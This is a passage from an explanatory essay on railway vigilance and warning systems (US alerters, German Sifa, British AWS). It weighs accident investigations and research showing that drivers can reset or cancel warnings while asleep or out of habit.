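It is hard to know what an alarm would have achieved. If the driver slept through four minutes of his own train's horn, he might well have slept through the alerter too, but then the brakes would have come on. If he had half woken and pressed the button, the train would have carried on. On the table's braking assumption, a train at 45 mph has to start braking about 45 seconds before the danger point, so a 20-second alarm would have had to begin at least 65 seconds before the collision, when the sequencer was still sounding.

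The Federal Railroad Administration was more cautious than the board. It wrote that it could not determine whether an alarm would have prevented the collision, only that one could have given the crew a chance to prevent it. It also pointed out that the driver may have been resetting the alerter by hand, which could not be ruled out because the recorder that would have shown it was destroyed. Its advisory came out a year before the board's final findings and explicitly assigned no cause.

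### What the authorities did about it

On 4 February 2015, before its investigation ended, the NTSB issued three urgent recommendations, whose recipients Hart lists. In one, it asked the Federal Railroad Administration to review its regulations and inspection manual and revise them as needed to prohibit automatic systems from resetting an alerter. In another, it asked the agency to notify railroads immediately of the accident and urge them to look for such resets. In the third, it asked three industry associations to pass the same warning on to their members.

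The agency took almost ten months to issue the notice, which appeared on 1 December. By then Union Pacific had modified the 40 locomotives, and the agency knew of no others with the fault. It still asked all freight railroads to check, especially those with alerters installed before June 2013.

In response to the first recommendation, the Federal Railroad Administration said its rule already prohibited what had happened. The rule counts "movement of the operator's horn activation handle" as a reset, and an automatic blast doesn't move the handle. But the prohibition did not yet apply to locomotives as old as these. In its *Report to Congress on Actions Taken to Implement Unmet Statutory Mandates* (2016), the agency said it had found no need to change the regulation. It planned instead to train its inspectors to test a variety of alerter inputs and to add this to their manual. The board classed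 this response as acceptable.

Guidance for inspectors followed, apparently in 2018. Herrmann's *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01* covers enforcement of the paragraph on the horn handle and, according to its title, the requirement for "a manual reset" to restart the timer. The agency's reading of the rule is reasonable, but it leaves much to the inspectors, because an alerter with this fault would pass the test that crews carry out before departure. In that test, they let the timer run out and check that the brakes come on. To find the fault, somebody has to start the horn sequencer and then leave the controls alone.

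### Calling another officer instead of stopping

At Hoxie, the second person was in the same cab at the same hour of the night and, according to the NTSB, was also asleep. On ships, by contrast, an officer's failure to respond triggers a call to someone elsewhere on board.

Under the International Maritime Organization's standard, a bridge navigational watch alarm counts down a set period of between 3 and 12 minutes, and the officer on watch restarts it by pressing a button on the bridge. If the officer doesn't press the button in time, a light flashes. If nobody responds within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge, and after another 15 seconds it sounds in the quarters of the master or a backup officer. Normally 90 seconds after that, it sounds where other crew members can hear it. Holding the button down does not extend the period, so leaving a weight on it does not prevent the alarm.

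A ship can't brake to a stop as a train does. It keeps moving for a long way after the engine stops, steers badly as it slows, and may then drift onto rocks or into the path of other ships. Calling a second officer also brings someone who can see why nobody answered, look at the chart and decide what to do, whereas a train's brakes do the same thing whatever the trouble is.

A timed check can be slow to bring help. At 15 knots a ship covers three nautical miles in 12 minutes, and the second officer still has to wake up, reach the bridge and work out where the ship is. This delay hardly matters in open sea, but close to the coast the second officer may arrive too late. If the first officer is drowsy but still pressing the button, the system calls nobody.

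A watch alarm can also be switched off, and the ship's master decides whether it is. An American locomotive, by contrast, may not lead a train at more than 25 mph without a working alerter. Unanswered watch alarms may wake the master or another officer, which gives them a reason to prefer the alarm off. If it is off, an officer alone on the bridge can fall asleep and no alarm will sound.

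## Resetting the device while asleep or close to it

A timed device can stop the train of a driver who falls asleep only if the driver also stops responding to it. In the 1970s, researchers at the University of Marburg in West Germany began to study whether drivers using Sifa do stop responding when they fall asleep. The German Federal Railway regarded correct operation of the device as a guarantee that the driver was alert and ready for crucial tasks. Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983) explain in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* why they doubted this. Psychologists measure sustained attention by asking people to watch for faint signals at unpredictable moments, and people miss more of them as their attention fades. Sifa's prompts come on a fixed schedule and its horn is unmistakable, so a driver might keep responding to them even when he is too inattentive to pass such a test.

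### What the drivers reported

The researchers first interviewed about 50 train drivers, who ranked shift work as the greatest strain of the job, closely followed by monotony. All of them found night runs at a constant high speed especially hard. They said deep sleep at the controls was rare but drowsiness was fairly common. Some described times when a driver had closed his eyes, snored or let his head drop, and had still worked the device a few times before the horn first sounded.

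All the drivers said that operating Sifa became easier with practice. After a couple of days they did it "instinctively", and after several months it was "second nature". The researchers also watched drivers during normal shifts. Most kept up a fairly steady rhythm, even while concentrating on driving. They typically released the pedal every 10 to 20 seconds, or 180 to 360 times an hour, which is far more often than Sifa requires. Some used both feet at once, but more often they alternated. Older drivers complained of back and leg pain, and some blamed the pedal for their varicose veins.

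The interviewers had no standard list of questions and pressed less hard when a driver seemed to regard the subject as taboo. Drivers have a reason to play down dozing at work, so it probably happens more often than they reported.

According to an earlier study for the West German transport ministry, which covered a very large number of drivers, horn warnings were uncommon and forced stops extremely rare. The interviewed drivers said that most forced stops happened at low speed or during shunting, when they were too busy to pay attention to the pedal. If so, Sifa was mostly stopping drivers who were awake.

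Drivers were often drowsy, but forced stops were uncommon. The drivers might have been rousing themselves in time or operating the device while drowsy. To find out, the researchers needed to record brain activity and pedal releases together. Technical problems and a lack of support from the railway authorities prevented them from doing this on a locomotive, so they put a simulated Sifa in a car and had people drive monotonous roads at night. Brain recordings and blink length showed that the drivers became less alert, and a camera and an observer recorded markedly worse driving. Even people with no Sifa training still operated the device satisfactorily.

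Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977) reported on this programme while it was under way, in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device*. They combined records from drivers on an electric locomotive with the car experiments and a laboratory simulation, and concluded that drivers develop a spontaneous rhythm that lets them operate the device correctly "even at low levels of vigilance". Four of the five authors also wrote the 1983 paper, so this is not independent confirmation.

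### A pedal in a dark, silent room

The final experiment did not include driving. The researchers had tried giving participants a main task alongside the pedal, but they could not tell which of the two a person was working at. They chose 160-minute sessions because much shorter ones did not reduce alertness enough and much longer ones would have put too much stress on too many participants.

Each participant sat in a darkened, soundproof chamber with an original Sifa pedal and a horn that sounded at 85 decibels. The participant first watched uneventful videos and tried to tell them apart, a sham task meant to bring everyone to a similar level of concentration and then wear it down. The participant then closed their eyes and did nothing but operate the pedal. Electrodes recorded brain activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG), and others recorded eye movements so the researchers could check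 that the eyes stayed shut.

The EEG of a relaxed, awake person with closed eyes typically shows alpha, a rhythm of 8 to 13 cycles per second. As the person drifts off, alpha fades and slower theta waves, at 3 to 7 cycles per second, replace it. Light sleep adds short bursts at 12 to 14 cycles per second, called sleep spindles.

The researchers divided one participant's recording into 180 windows of 30 seconds and calculated which frequencies dominated in each. A large share of the activity was slow, indicating states from deep drowsiness to light sleep. Yet this person released the pedal at fairly steady intervals of well under 20 seconds and received no warnings.

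This result does not show whether the foot moved during sleep. The releases were less than 20 seconds apart, so every 30-second window contained at least one, and averaging brain activity over the window would hide a brief awakening around a release. The researchers therefore also examined the raw traces second by second.

One trace begins with light sleep, with spindles. When the lamp came on, the sleep pattern continued for the full 2.5 seconds before the horn, which is unsurprising because the person's eyes were closed. The pattern continued briefly after the horn began, then the EEG changed abruptly to fast activity, at 14 to 30 cycles per second, followed by alpha.

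A second trace from the same person contains two releases without any warning. One came straight after light sleep and the other after deep drowsiness. Both times the EEG changed much as it had after the horn, starting shortly before the foot moved. In another recording, alpha activity kept rising for several seconds after each release.

### A brief arousal timed to each cycle

Peter and colleagues suggest that drivers learn this pattern by conditioning. The horn is unpleasant and an emergency stop is worse, and a driver who releases the pedal in time avoids both. After enough repetitions, they propose, the driver's nervous system begins to produce brief arousals timed to the device. Each arousal makes the driver alert enough to move a foot, and then the driver becomes drowsy again until the next one.

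The paper states that drivers release Sifa during arousals, not while asleep, and that they are asleep or deeply drowsy in the seconds between. A release is therefore reasonable evidence that the driver was partly awake at that moment, but not evidence of the driver's state since the previous release. At 160 km/h, a driver who rouses every 15 seconds travels about 670 metres between releases.

A driver might notice a signal during one of these arousals, but the researchers considered an adequate reaction to anything unexpected "extremely improbable" at such low levels of alertness. They inferred this from the EEG and did not present participants with anything unexpected.

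The paper presents only sample recordings, does not report how many participants behaved this way, and states that its results "do not allow general conclusions". The chamber was also much duller than a cab, which has lights, vibration, a radio and a view. The pedal was the participants' only task, so any effort they could still make went into it. A drowsy driver with a train to run might neglect the pedal sooner. The car experiments suggest otherwise, but the 1983 paper only summarises them.

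The traces also allow another explanation. People in light sleep rouse briefly from time to time anyway, and perhaps the participants released the pedal whenever this happened. If so, the rhythm would come from sleep, not learning. Comparing people who have used the device for years with people who have never used it is one way to investigate this.

Later laboratory experiments, under similarly monotonous conditions, compared twelve experienced train drivers with twelve truck drivers with no Sifa training. Nine of the train drivers fell into light sleep at least once, compared with four of the truck drivers. Despite this, the train drivers operated the device better, receiving significantly fewer horn warnings relative to how often they were in light sleep. The truck drivers made three errors that would have set off the emergency brakes, while the train drivers made no major errors.

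This fits the idea that people learn to time the arousals. It also suggests that Sifa is least able to detect sleep in the drivers who have used it longest. With only twelve people in each group, the difference between nine and four could easily be due to chance. The two occupations may also differ in other ways, such as how much night work people do and how readily they doze. The result for horn warnings is harder to dismiss, because it takes account of how often each group was in light sleep.

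In the experiments, a driver's heart rate also rose when he released the pedal after a spell of light sleep, and it peaked only after his foot had finished moving. The researchers regarded this as needless strain. They thought that repeatedly rousing himself for the pedal tired a driver on a dull run more than the dullness itself.

### Pressing a pedal and not remembering it

Very sleepy people sometimes continue a routine task with little awareness of what they are doing, and may not remember it afterwards. Sleep specialists call this automatic behaviour. Donald Tepas, a psychologist who studied sleep and shift work, explained it to American investigators at a public hearing on a 1988 train collision. The NTSB's *Head-End Collision of Consolidated Rail Corporation Freight Trains UBT-506 and TV-61* (1989) summarises his testimony that people in every stage of sleep can make "simple, discriminative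 responses to simple stimuli". His example was someone who turns off an alarm clock and has no memory of it later.

Tepas also said that during a microsleep a person does not perform at all, and responds only to something very intense, very unusual or particularly meaningful. An alarm warning that the train will stop unless the driver responds may be meaningful enough. But a sound that gets through to a sleeping driver can also wake them, so it is hard to predict whether the driver will respond by reflex or wake up.

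Tepas thought that a driver could press the pedal while still asleep, whereas the Marburg researchers found a short arousal around each release. He relied on general sleep research and a demonstration of the equipment, while they had recordings of people operating a pedal. Their account is better supported, but their participants mostly acted before any alarm, and Tepas was describing a response to one. On either account, the driver may sincerely deny having slept or pressed anything.

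A driver's denial, or the lack of one, is therefore weak evidence. Tepas said that workers without special training are unreliable judges of how fatigue affects their own performance. He also cited studies in Japan, France, Sweden and China in which entire train crews fell asleep on duty even though they knew researchers were recording them.

### Thompsontown, 1988

On the morning of 14 January 1988, a Conrail coal train passed a stop signal near Thompsontown, Pennsylvania, at about 40 mph and collided head-on with a freight train carrying truck trailers. The driver and brakeman of each train died. The NTSB concluded that the coal train's driver had probably acknowledged two warnings in his sleep.

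The device was triggered by signal changes, not by a timer. The driver had two pedals. He had to hold the left one down continuously, as a dead man's control. He used the right one to acknowledge changes in the cab signals, a display inside the locomotive that repeated the trackside signals. Whenever the display changed to a more restrictive indication, an electronic warble sounded, and the brakes would come on within 8 seconds unless the driver pressed and released the right pedal, so holding it down permanently did not work.

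The warble should have sounded twice as the train approached the stop signal, first at a signal about 2.2 miles before it and then about a mile before it. At the train's speed, the two would have been about two minutes apart. The driver did not slow down for either.

The locomotives' data recorders logged only speed, time and distance. They show that the train kept going but not what the driver did with either pedal, so the investigators had to work that out by elimination. They considered three possibilities: the crew had disabled the system, the system had broken down, or it had worked and the driver had acknowledged both warnings without acting on them.

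Conrail argued that the crew must have disabled the system, which it called "the only logical explanation". It offered no evidence for this, and its own chief mechanical officer's testimony contradicted the claim. The investigators found the valve for cutting out the system halfway between its two positions, with the wire seal stretched and broken. Tests showed that the system would still work with the valve in that position, and the collision could have moved the valve. They never found the valve for cutting out the dead man's pedal.

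A breakdown is harder to rule out. In February 1988, Conrail crews reported five failures of the same kind of system, nearly all in freezing weather. Two were on one locomotive of the same model and age as the one at Thompsontown. On one trip, its driver reported that the display had changed six times with no warble or braking. Inspectors later found water and a sliver of metal in one of its valves, and the valve stuck when they chilled it. In another test, a valve containing about an ounce of water worked normally after a day at 25°F, but it was about 7°F near the collision site on the morning of the accident.

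The NTSB considered a breakdown extremely unlikely, because it had thorough documentation of such problems on only one of more than 1,400 locomotives with the system. This understates the possibility, because a fault that is rare among all locomotives may be much more common among those that have just run past a stop signal without braking. But the two drivers who had handled the train earlier on the trip said the system was working.

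The evidence that the driver was asleep is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on the pedals. Automatic detectors along the line checked passing trains for faults and reported the result by radio, and drivers had to reply. Tapes show that this driver answered each of the first six detectors within 8 seconds. The seventh got no identifiable reply, although there was a garbled transmission 20 seconds later, and the eighth, a little over four miles before the stop signal, got none.

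He had also slept very little in the 24 hours or so before the collision, spending about an hour and a half in bed and taking a one-hour nap. In the previous 90 days he had started work from his home terminal 29 times, at 26 different times of day.

The train's recorded speed suggests he woke at least once. After he failed to answer the seventh detector, the train slowed for a speed restriction on a downhill stretch, which it is unlikely to have done without braking. The NTSB therefore thought he had slept for 10 to 12 minutes, woken to slow the train, and fallen asleep again.

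If the system was working, the driver stopped giving spoken replies but kept pressing the pedal. This would make sense, because replying meant listening to a message and saying something that fitted it, while answering the warble only meant moving a foot that may already have been resting against the pedal. In *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter to Conrail, the NTSB asked for a device that would require more thought. But the driver may instead have woken briefly at each warble, pressed the pedal, and fallen asleep again before taking in the display.

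### Sugar Valley, 1990

The NTSB's *Collision and Derailment of Norfolk Southern Train 188* (1991) covers an accident for which investigators had a better data recorder and a driver who survived. At about 3.13 a.m. on 9 August 1990, train 188 was in a siding near Sugar Valley, Georgia, where it was supposed to stop to let another freight train pass. It ran through the stop signal at the end of the siding and hit the other train almost head-on, killing three people.

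The driver testified that he had seen the stop signal and called it out to his conductor, who had repeated it. He next remembered seeing the signal again, along with the other train's headlight, and applying the emergency brakes. He could not account for the time in between and thought he must have "nodded off". He had been awake for about 17 and a half hours.

He also misremembered his speed, saying that he had entered the siding at 27 mph when the recorder shows 38 mph. The NTSB saw this as a sign that he was already struggling to stay awake. The speed may have a simpler explanation, since the motor-driven brake on his second locomotive had failed about 25 minutes before the accident.

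The recorder then shows that the train slowed to about 20 mph and the driver opened the throttle in steps to full power. As the train picked up speed, he reduced the throttle by one step and then another, apparently to keep to the siding's limit of 25 mph. These adjustments made sense for a train passing through the siding, but this one had to stop. In a later test with a similar train, the driver reduced the throttle almost to idle after entering the siding, and the train came to rest about 200 feet before the signal without further braking.

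Each of these throttle movements also reset the alerter. If the driver was half asleep at the time, he was resetting it through ordinary, fairly competent driving.

The NTSB also suggested that he had reset the alerter by reflex during the final approach. The recorder shows no action between his last throttle movement and the emergency braking. The investigators reasoned that the alerter should have gone off during this gap, and that he must have responded because the train had not stopped. They thought the flashing light, bright enough to see through closed eyelids in a dark cab, might have prompted him to touch the reset switch without fully waking up.

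The timings in their own reports do not support this. At this speed, the alerter's light came on 60 seconds after the last reset, the whistle followed 10 seconds later, and the brakes came on after 87 to 90 seconds. The driver last moved the throttle about 2,500 feet before the point of collision and applied the emergency brakes 361 feet before it. The NTSB's letter to the Federal Railroad Administration, *Safety Recommendation* (1991), gives the train's average speed as 27 mph, or 39.6 feet per second, so the two actions were about 54 seconds apart.

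| Seconds after the last throttle movement | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| about 54 | The driver applies the emergency brakes | recorder distances and average speed |
| 60 | The alerter's light would come on | alerter setting |
| about 64 | The trains collide | recorder, 9.5 seconds after braking |
| 70 | The whistle would sound | alerter setting |
| 87 to 90 | The alerter would apply the brakes | alerter setting |

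The driver therefore braked before the light was due, and the trains collided before the alerter could have acted. This explains why it did not stop the train, even without a reset. The investigators considered their inference reasonable if the last throttle movement was at least 2,376 feet from the accident, the distance the train covered in 60 seconds. But this shows only that the light might have come on before the impact, not that the alerter would have braked the train.

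The distances are approximate. If the last throttle movement was about 250 feet further back, the light would have come on just before the driver looked up, and may have woken him. The alerter would have braked the train before he did only if the distance was wrong by about 1,300 feet.

The driver testified to one reset, which he said he made when the alerter went off about midway through the siding. Because he remembered it, this reset is a poor example of a reflex during sleep.

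The evidence that he was not paying attention near the end is much better. In tests, crews could see the signal from 1,385 feet away, which gave him about 35 seconds to notice it before he reached it. The NTSB did not settle on one reason, and gave the probable cause as a driver who was "asleep, distracted, or inattentive". It also judged the alerter so easy to reset that a driver could do it "without conscious thought", which may well be true, but the accident does not demonstrate it.

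On 2 July 1997, two Union Pacific freight trains collided near Delia, Kansas, killing one crew member. The NTSB's *Collision Between Union Pacific Freight Trains MKSNP-01 and ZSEME-29 near Delia, Kansas* (1999) lists safety issues in the driver's performance, the railroad's fatigue education programme, teamwork among crews and systems for keeping trains apart. The list does not include the alerter, so the collision provides little evidence about resets, although it was related to fatigue.

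### Do tired drivers miss more prompts?

If tired drivers often miss prompts, timed devices detect more fatigue than the German experiments suggest. In *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*, Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues tested this, among other things, with 14 professional drivers in a realistic simulator. Each driver supervised a self-driving train on three journeys and only had to respond to reminders from the dead man's handle and sound the horn at objects on the track. During the second journey, they also spent 55 minutes on a demanding memory task meant to tire them.

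The drivers missed more reminders on the third journey than on the first. The effect size, a rank-biserial correlation, was 0.637, which the researchers call large. On the usual definition, this means that when the drivers' changes are ranked by size, those who missed more reminders account for about 82% of the rank total. But the p-value was 0.25, far from statistical significance, so the study doesn't establish that tiredness caused the extra misses. With only 14 drivers, it could easily have failed to detect a real effect.

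The researchers also state that every measure changed in the expected direction, which is inconsistent with their heartbeat results. They expected the variability of the drivers' heartbeats to rise with fatigue, but report that it was significantly lower on the third journey. That decrease was their only statistically significant result, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the other results until the researchers publish a fuller account.

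Even if tired drivers miss more reminders, this does not conflict with the German findings, because the simulator drivers were mentally tired and nothing indicates that they were in light sleep. Sifa would also detect fatigue better in a driver who waits for each reminder than in an equally tired driver who keeps up a faster rhythm.

The learned rhythm probably fails eventually too. The snoring drivers in the German interviews worked the pedal a few times, but then the horn sounded. If they kept to the usual interval of 10 to 20 seconds, they operated the device for perhaps a minute while drowsy or asleep. A train at 160 km/h covers more than two and a half kilometres in that time.

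How many times a driver can cancel an actual alarm without waking up is less clear. The NTSB thought that a sleeping driver had done it twice at Thompsontown. Its later view, after the Anding collision, was that four or five alarms in a row would probably make a driver more aware. The two views are compatible, since each alarm may make the next one more likely to wake the driver. However, nobody recorded the presses at Thompsontown, and the alarms at Anding were hypothetical, so neither accident shows how many alarms it takes to wake a driver.

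## Cancelling a warning while awake without acting on it

A driver can also be wide awake, hear a warning of a real danger, silence it and drive on. The best evidence for this comes from the Automatic Warning System (AWS), the British in-cab warning. Resetting a vigilance timer without thinking defeats only a check on the driver's alertness, but cancelling an AWS warning the same way may silence the warning of a red signal.

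### From the track magnet to the sunflower

AWS uses magnets between the rails, which in Britain are usually about 180 metres before the signal. A receiver on a train passing over them detects whether the signal is clear. If the signal is green, a bell or chime sounds in the cab and the driver need not respond. If it is yellow, double yellow or red, a horn sounds and the driver has a few seconds to press a cancel button. Pressing it stops the horn and changes a round indicator on the desk from black to a pattern of yellow and black spokes, known as the sunflower, which stays on as a reminder until the next magnet. If the driver doesn't press the button in time, the emergency brakes come on.

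Cancelling the horn also cancels the braking, and from then on only the driver can slow the train. In *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, a study for RSSB, McLeod, Walker and Mills trace AWS back to semaphore signals, which had movable arms. Modern colour-light signals can show four indications, but AWS still only separates green from everything else. The study quotes the railway writer Vaughan on the 1936 version: "No-one ever thought that the driver would ignore the warning".

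Railways later put magnets before speed restrictions and some level crossings too, so the same horn can now have several causes.

| Cause of the horn | What the driver must do | When the driver can carry on as before |
|---|---|---|
| Double yellow signal | expect a single yellow at the next signal | the train is already slow enough |
| Single yellow signal | be ready to stop at the next signal | the train is already slow enough |
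| Red signal | stop before it | never |
| Speed restriction | slow down to the lower limit | the train is already below the limit |
| Level crossing | check that the crossing is safe to pass | the crossing is clear |

The sunflower is just as ambiguous, because it shows only that the last warning was a horn. McLeod and colleagues describe a place where the speed limit drops from 90 mph, but trains have just left a slower stretch and can't yet be going faster than 60. The horn sounds for the lower limit every day, and drivers rightly cancel it and do nothing more. If the signal just before that warning is yellow, the driver cancels two horns in quick succession. The driver may then assume the sunflower refers only to the speed limit, when it also means that the next signal is red.

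The researchers call it a mode error when a driver cancels a warning correctly but misreads what it refers to. In British incident records from 1996 to 2002, the most common cause of signals passed at danger (SPADs) was drivers failing to respond to a caution signal, and the researchers take these failures to be mode errors. But some of the drivers may have forgotten the signal or misjudged their braking, which would look much the same in the records.

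### Ladbroke Grove and other collisions

At 8.09 am on 5 October 1999, a three-car commuter train that had just left London's Paddington station passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and hit an oncoming high-speed train at a combined speed of about 130 mph. The collision killed 31 people, including both drivers, and injured more than 400. Before the collision, the commuter train's driver had acknowledged as many as three AWS warnings, each time preventing the brakes from coming on.

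The driver could not explain what he had seen. *Quantitative modelling in cognitive ergonomics* uses the public inquiry's report and train recorder data to estimate how likely he was to have observed the signals, identified them correctly and checked them again. The study's recommendations concern the design and placement of signals, which would matter little if he had not been looking. The inquiry, led by Lord Cullen, concluded that he had probably believed he had a proceed signal, because the signal was hard to see and the low sun made it harder.

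If he mistook the red light for a yellow one, the horn could not have corrected him, however carefully he listened, because it sounds the same at both.

People who know railways well have found such accidents hard to believe. McLeod and colleagues quote another railway writer, Stanley Hall, on the 1996 collision at Watford Junction. To him it seemed "inconceivable" that a driver could acknowledge two warnings and still not brake for the red signal, "yet it happens".

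It is often unclear how alert a driver was when cancelling a warning. On 5 July 2022, a freight train passed a red signal at Loversall Carr Junction, near Doncaster, and hit the back of a stationary one at 28 mph. RSSB's *Collision at Loversall Carr Junction* records that the moving train had already passed a signal showing two flashing yellow lights and another showing one. If the train's AWS was working, the driver must have cancelled a horn at each of these signals, or the train would have stopped. But in *Collision between two freight trains at Loversall Carr Junction, Doncaster, July 2022* (2023), Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch attributed the accident to a loss of awareness in a driver who was "probably fatigued". In that respect, the accident resembles the American collisions of 1988 and 1990 more than Ladbroke Grove.

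RAIB is still investigating a more recent collision near Bedford, where a passenger train ran into a stationary one on 19 June 2026, killing its driver and injuring more than 160 people. White reports in *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire* that the moving train passed a red signal at 58 mph and accelerated further, then braked 10 seconds before the impact. Hutchinson (2026) describes a sequence of missed warnings and unrecognised alarms in *Bedford train crash report highlights technical faults and missed warnings*, but the investigators have not yet established why the train passed the signal.

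According to The Straits Times' *Driver killed in UK train collision passed red signal, say investigators*, the train in front was stationary because a fault in its own AWS had put the brakes on. This needless stop left it in the path of the train behind.

### What drivers say about automatic cancelling

McLeod and colleagues asked 277 drivers whether they had ever cancelled an AWS warning automatically, and 155 (56%) said they had. Of these, about three-quarters said it had happened a few times (between one and six), and roughly a tenth said it happened every week or more often. Their reasons included the large number of warnings and long spells of running on caution signals. About a fifth of the reasons concerned horns for something other than a signal. One driver said the horn for a temporary speed restriction sometimes seemed less important than the signals coming up.

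These answers could understate or overstate how often drivers cancel warnings automatically. A driver is unlikely to notice an automatic press, let alone remember it years later, so "a few times" may be far too low. But some drivers may have taken "automatically" to mean a quick, practised press made while knowing what the signal showed. The survey is good evidence that most drivers recognise the experience, but weak evidence of how often it happens.

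Confusion about the warnings was less common than automatic cancelling. About 16% of the drivers had at some time been unsure what a warning meant, although more than three-quarters had come across a magnet they weren't expecting. Drivers also liked AWS and said the network would be less safe if the horn sounded only for signals. They may well be right, because a horn that is usually redundant can still remind the occasional driver who has forgotten a speed restriction. But each extra use also adds to the horns that drivers cancel without needing to do anything else.

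### Pressing before the horn sounds

The researchers also obtained data from a train's recorder for one driver on one route on one day. The data included 11 horn warnings. For 7 of them, the driver was already pressing the cancel button before the horn began, apparently because he had seen the magnet on the track ahead.

On the other four, he pressed the button an average of 0.60 seconds after the horn started. The slowest press took 0.89 seconds, and the other three took about half a second each, the fastest 0.49. Half a second is long enough to hear a horn and move a hand, but hardly long enough to find a signal, identify it and decide whether to brake.

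However, the driver may have done all that already. A signal is often in view for many seconds before the train reaches the magnet, and a driver who has read it has no reason to delay cancelling the horn. An early or very fast press therefore doesn't show whether the driver knew what was ahead. The recorder also shows one press after a bell, which needs no response. A single press proves little, but a habit of pressing whenever AWS makes a sound would explain it, while understanding the signal would not.

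The driver's next actions are just as hard to interpret. He began to brake after three of the 11 cancellations and was accelerating after five. McLeod and colleagues say this was "for the most part entirely appropriate and legitimate", even though the system is meant to prompt drivers to slow down. A train pulling out of a station towards a yellow signal has to speed up before it has any reason to slow down, and a train that is well below a new speed limit may accelerate up to it. An analyst who counted every cancellation without braking as an error would therefore mostly be counting good driving. To identify errors, the analyst would have to know what the signal showed, how far away the next one was and how fast the train was going.

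The sample is also odd in that the horn never sounded after the driver had started to brake, although a driver who reads signals early should often be braking by the time he reaches the magnet. The researchers expected this to be fairly common and could not explain why it was missing. With only 11 warnings, its absence may be chance, but it is a reason not to treat this driver as typical.

### An Italian display that drivers did not read

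Evidence from Italy suggests that providing more information with the warning is not enough to solve the problem. Pasquini, Rizzo and Save (2004), in *A methodology for the analysis of SPAD*, combined records of past incidents with observation of how drivers worked, and illustrated the method with a real incident. They found that drivers' procedures sometimes differed considerably from what the designers had assumed.

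In that incident, a driver missed a stop signal despite an audible warning that he had to acknowledge with a button. *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Italian researchers saw many experienced drivers in other cabs keep a finger on the acknowledgement button, ready to silence the alert as soon as it sounded. Many pressed it without looking at the display that showed what the alert meant. The researchers explained that drivers had come to regard the alerts as a distraction to get rid of because they were usually uninformative or inaccurate.

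Unlike the sunflower, the Italian display showed what the warning meant. But a driver could press the button to acknowledge the warning without looking at the display, so the better information helped only if the driver read it.

The drivers' habit was also fairly reasonable. If an experienced driver learns nothing new from most alerts, looking down at each one takes his eyes off the track for no benefit. In practice, the alert interrupted drivers who were already attending to something more useful, though the designers had presumably expected it to direct attention to the display.

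### How the press comes apart from its meaning

In negative reinforcement, an action becomes more likely because it removes or prevents something unpleasant. Pressing the AWS button silences the horn at once and prevents an emergency stop. It does this every time, whether or not the driver has looked at the signal.

Looking at the signal brings a benefit much less regularly, because it changes what the driver does only when the train is going too fast for what lies ahead. Otherwise, a driver who looks carefully and one who doesn't will both press the button and carry on at the same speed. Even when the signal matters, the consequence of ignoring it comes long after the press has silenced the warning. Over thousands of warnings, the driver therefore gets constant practice at pressing but only occasional practice at pressing and then braking.

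This kind of learning also tends to make people act earlier, in response to whatever reliably comes before the unpleasant event. Drivers can see the magnet on the track before the horn sounds, so they can learn to respond to the magnet instead. That would account for the 7 presses that came before the horn. The Marburg researchers proposed something similar for Sifa, though their participants were drowsy and these drivers need not be.

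This account of how a driver could come to press without taking in the signal is plausible but has not been demonstrated. Nobody has followed new drivers through their first years to see whether their presses become faster while their knowledge of the last signal gets worse. Most presses probably have a simpler explanation, which is that good drivers read signals early and press quickly because they already know what the signal shows. Both explanations can easily be true of the same driver on the same trip.

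If the learning account is right, removing needless warnings should make drivers take the remaining ones more seriously. Several proposals by McLeod and colleagues follow this reasoning. One is to abolish drops in the speed limit, and their magnets, where trains are too slow to be affected. Another is to sometimes set emergency speed restrictions at a different speed from the one at which drivers normally run past a single yellow. When the two speeds are the same, drivers only have to cancel the horn, whereas a different limit would require them to act after cancelling it. McLeod and colleagues did not test either idea.

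The researchers based these proposals partly on 20 imagined but realistic situations, drawn largely from conversations with drivers. For each situation, they marked which of 18 possible causes of error might be present. Four came up most often: the driver's expectations about the route, uncertainty about what a warning referred to, a sunflower indicator with more than one possible meaning, and warnings that needed no action. But these counts depend on which situations the researchers chose to include, so they don't measure how often each cause leads to errors on real railways.

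### Twenty warnings before a red signal

An incident in Brisbane, where Queensland Rail also uses AWS, shows how a driver can cancel a warning and, within a few seconds, fail to act on the signal. ATSB's *Signal passed at danger involving passenger train TE43* (2025) reconstructs the incident from the train's recorder. On the morning of 24 May 2023, a driver with about 25 years' experience stopped at Fortitude Valley station. On the way in, the driver had cancelled a warning triggered by the yellow signal at the far end of the platform. The next signal was red, and another train was waiting beyond it.

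The driver pulled away, reached 50 km/h and shut off the power. At some point after leaving the platform, the driver had a sneezing fit. At 9.44 the train crossed the magnet for the red signal. The alarm sounded and the driver pressed the button, but later had no memory of doing so. About three seconds after the alarm began, the driver recognised the red light and braked. The train stopped 64 metres past the signal and 296 metres behind the other train. Nobody was hurt, and the dead man's system never activated.

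Since Park Road, five stations before Fortitude Valley, the driver had acknowledged 20 warnings of signals that were not clear. The whole trip up to then had taken about 33 minutes, so the warnings came at least once every 100 seconds on average, approximately. The driver had also acknowledged one of three alerts for clear signals, which need no acknowledgement. As with the bell in the British sample, this unneeded response fits a habit of responding to the equipment more than to the signal.

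The ATSB concluded that the earlier alerts had probably influenced the driver to press the button without identifying the red signal. It also thought that the sneezing had probably impaired the driver, and that the alerts and the sneezing may have had a combined effect. The driver felt fully alert at the time but tested positive for COVID-19 about 12 hours later. It is hard to know how much the repeated alerts contributed, because a driver having a sneezing fit might have pressed the button without thinking even without them.

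The magnet was only about 80 metres before the signal, and Queensland Rail's rules limited trains to 20 km/h there. A train at 50 km/h covers that distance in less than six seconds. In the three seconds between the alarm and the first braking, the train travelled about 40 metres. If the driver had braked in the same way as soon as the alarm began, the train would still have run roughly 20 metres past the signal. The warning at the red signal therefore came too late to prevent the SPAD, which made the yellow signal at the platform the critical one.

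The driver had cancelled the warning for the yellow signal before stopping for passengers. During a station stop, a driver attends to the doors and the timetable and can easily forget an earlier warning. One of the 20 situations in the British study is very similar, with a driver who cancels a caution warning, stops at a station, and sets off again towards a signal at danger with the sunflower still showing.

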